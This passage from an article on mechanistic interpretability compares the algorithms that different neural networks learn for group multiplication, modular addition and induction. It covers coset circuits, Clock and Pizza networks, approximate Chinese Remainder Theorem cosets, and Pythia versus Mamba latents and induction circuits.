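A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) suggested that networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. They proposed this as a general algorithm for all groups, a class of mathematical structures that includes permutations and modular addition. The Clock algorithm would be a special case, because a rotation can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix.

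*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign of a permutation, a single number that is 1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. The paper instead found circuits based on cosets, which divide a group into equal-sized sets. For example, all the permutations that move the second item to fourth place form a coset. If one permutation moves the second item to fourth place, and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to first, the combination moves the second item to first place. Many facts of this kind together determine the answer without any matrices.

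The two explanations are hard to tell apart because functions that are constant on certain cosets make a network look, in a Fourier analysis, as if it uses a particular matrix representation. Stander and colleagues prove that, for the cosets they observed, a score based on the number of shared cosets also correlates with the quantity that the matrix explanation predicts. Agreement with the predicted outputs was therefore weak evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, since the formula could fit well even if they did not.

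### One algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock networks, Pizza networks and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention, all use the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one replace a calculation with a large modulus by several with smaller moduli, no two of which have a common factor. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, one can add their remainders modulo 7, which gives 3, and modulo 13, which gives 10. The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 with both remainders.

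When the modulus is 91, the numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 form a coset, and a neuron can pick it out. A neuron with frequency 13 that computes cos(2π · 13*x*/91) has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 7. But 59 is prime, so the numbers modulo 59 cannot be split in this way. For such cases, McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers for which a neuron has almost the same value.

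A neuron with frequency 17 might respond most strongly to the number *c*. Because 17 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 59, moving seven places from *c* turns the angle by only 1/59 of a circle. The response is 0.994 of the maximum at *c* + 7 and 0.977 at *c* + 14, but −0.24 at *c* + 1. The neuron's approximate coset is therefore …, *c* − 14, *c* − 7, *c*, *c* + 7, *c* + 14, … . Frequency remapping lists the numbers in steps of seven, which makes the neuron look as if it had frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues used this remapping to compare neurons with different frequencies and found that neurons from Clock, Pizza and MLP networks looked alike.

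A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones, but several frequencies together separate it clearly. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had main frequencies of 17, 3 and 44, at which the right answer is hard to distinguish from numbers 7, 20 and 4 places away, respectively. If each frequency contributes a logit of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the right answer scores 3.00 in total and the best wrong answer scores 1.94. With frequency 17 alone, the scores would be 1.00 and 0.994.

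McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus *n*. With *m* frequencies picked at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

This gives four frequencies for *n* = 59 and seven for *n* = 3,481 (59 squared) if the right answer is to lead by 10% of its own score with probability one half. The number of frequencies in trained Clock, Pizza and MLP networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which use about *n*/2. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number so much.

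This account explains why a search for matching features can fail between two networks that do the same thing. Zhong and colleagues' network used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The main network of Yip and colleagues had nearly the same design and the same modulus, but used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Over the full set of inputs, waves of different frequencies have a correlation of zero, so if each neuron were a pure wave at its main frequency, no neuron in one network would match any in the other. A researcher would be right to conclude from this that the networks use different features, but wrong to conclude that they use different algorithms.

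### How much of the difference remains

The abstract algorithm would be uninteresting if every network that solves the task counted as using it. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response automatically activates on an approximate coset, so their evidence depends on whether real neurons respond in waves. They tested this by replacing neurons with fitted waves in networks trained under many different settings, and accuracy usually stayed at 100%. Networks trained with modulus 66, which has smaller factors, also learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than other frequencies. A network that used a lookup table would not fit the abstract algorithm, and perhaps neither would one with Zhong and colleagues' line-like embeddings.

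Their fits also show a difference below this level. Sums of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* were enough to describe every layer of the MLPs, but only the first layer of multi-layer transformers. Describing the later layers also required waves in *a* + *b*.

A later paper by an overlapping team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), questions whether Clock and Pizza differ even at the lower level. The team took the trained Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and studied each group's values before ReLU. In both models, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points for all the input pairs filled a disc. The Pizza algorithm should produce a disc because the midpoints lie inside the circle, whereas the Clock algorithm should produce points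 only on the circle's edge.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group of neurons forms either a disc or a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface). One condition is that each neuron computes cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′). If φ and φ′ are equal for every neuron, the result is a disc, and otherwise it is a torus. The evidence against the Clock algorithm comes from the trained networks. The proof alone cannot rule it out, because it assumes a sum that can never produce a wave in *a* + *b*.

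Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm does not arise naturally in practice. But the two published networks differ in their gradients and in how their logits depend on *a* − *b*. The gradients can differ even if the first layers contain the same disc, because gradients measure the effect of moving the embeddings away from the values seen in training. The logits can differ if one network compensates better for opposite pairs, as Yip and colleagues' network did. It is therefore now doubtful that these differences come from two algorithms. A clearer low-level difference is that an MLP forms a torus when it receives the two embeddings side by side and a disc when it receives their sum.

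### Transformers and Mamba: matching latents

Mamba processes text without attention. Each layer keeps a state that it updates at every token. A short convolution combines the last few tokens before they enter the state. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to the transformer Pythia-160M. Both models used the same tokenizer and training dataset.

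Mamba has no close counterpart of a transformer's neurons, so Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each layer of both models. For every Pythia latent, they looked for the Mamba latent in any layer whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. They then repeated the search in three other settings to find out what the correlations meant:

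| Search for counterparts of Pythia's latents in | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | below about 0.2 |

Changing the architecture accounts for only about 14% of the gap between the average correlation of 0.681 and a perfect correlation. Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the average by 0.194, retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. The same ordering appeared with a different kind of SAE, with other datasets and with models of 2.8 billion parameters. Without these comparisons, 0.681 might look like a sign that the architectures represent somewhat different things.

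The last step is less certain than the others because it depends on the direction of the search. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so a Pythia latent had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia model, and having more candidates raises the best correlation a little. Searching from Mamba to Pythia gave an average of 0.74, higher than the average between two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which match more easily.

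Wang and colleagues did not interpret low correlations as evidence of missing features. Latents for single tokens often correlated almost perfectly, but latents for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both fired on the same theme, because each responded most strongly to different examples. One pair responded to books and other creative works in both models but correlated at only about 0.36. Most Pythia latents with a best correlation below 0.2 had no clear meaning. The general link between complexity and lower correlation relies on GPT-4o's ratings of how complex each latent is, which explained only 29% of the variance in human experts' ratings. Wang and colleagues report that they could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

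### Induction in Mamba

The difference they did find came from studying a circuit. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, a language model will tend to predict "Curie" next. In transformers, this usually takes two attention heads. A previous-token head copies information about "Marie" to the position of "Curie". When "Marie" appears again, an induction head finds the position that holds this information and copies "Curie" from it.

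To see how Mamba does this, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on a sequence of the form A B … A, and on a corrupted version with a different token in place of B. They then replaced one component's values in the first run with those from the second and measured how much the logit for B fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered it by 8 to 10, depending on the distance between the two As, and replacing the state in layer 20 lowered it by up to 2. They describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, although replacing the state in layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 when the As were 64 or 128 tokens apart.

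Next they patched the input to layer 17's state one position at a time:

| Position patched | Change in the logit for B |
|---|---|
| First A | 0 |
| B | about 0 |
| Token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |

Mamba writes the information about B into its state one token late. Patching the convolution's inputs showed that the convolution takes A from two positions back and B from one position back, and passes both on together. Mamba could have written B into the state immediately, and Wang and colleagues do not know why it doesn't. They found the same delay in a second task, in which the model must identify who receives a gift.

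Wang and colleagues conclude that Transformers and Mamba use the same induction algorithm. Each stores a token together with the one before it, then looks up the pair when the earlier token appears again. They base this conclusion on a comparison of the steps and acknowledge that they have no numerical measure of how similar two circuits are. They report patching results only for Mamba and take the transformer's circuit from earlier work.

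The delay is much better evidence of a difference than a low correlation between latents, because patching at B had almost no effect, while patching one token later had a large effect.

### Which description the difference belongs to

In both cases, whether the networks differ depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for exploring a graph. Two implementations that use different data structures can produce very different machine code, but both still perform breadth-first search.

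| Description | Modular addition | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall method | Same: combine approximate cosets from a few frequencies | Same: store pairs of tokens and look them up |
| How the parts carry it out | Different between some architectures; disputed for Clock and Pizza | Different: attention heads, or a convolution and a state |
| Individual features | Different frequencies in different training runs | Unknown |

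Any two networks that solve the same task are the same at a sufficiently abstract level, since both solve it. McCracken and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that run it. They place their approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the level of the problem, but it fits better at the level of the algorithm, because a lookup table would solve the same problem without it.

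The right level also depends on what a researcher wants to do. To predict whether a model will complete a repeated name, she needs to know only that it stores and looks up pairs of tokens. But the off-by-one difference matters if she wants to stop Mamba from storing the name, because she has to intervene one token after it. Likewise, she can't predict which pairs of inputs are hardest for a network just from knowing that it adds numbers with approximate cosets. She needs to know its frequencies, which can differ between two networks with the same architecture.
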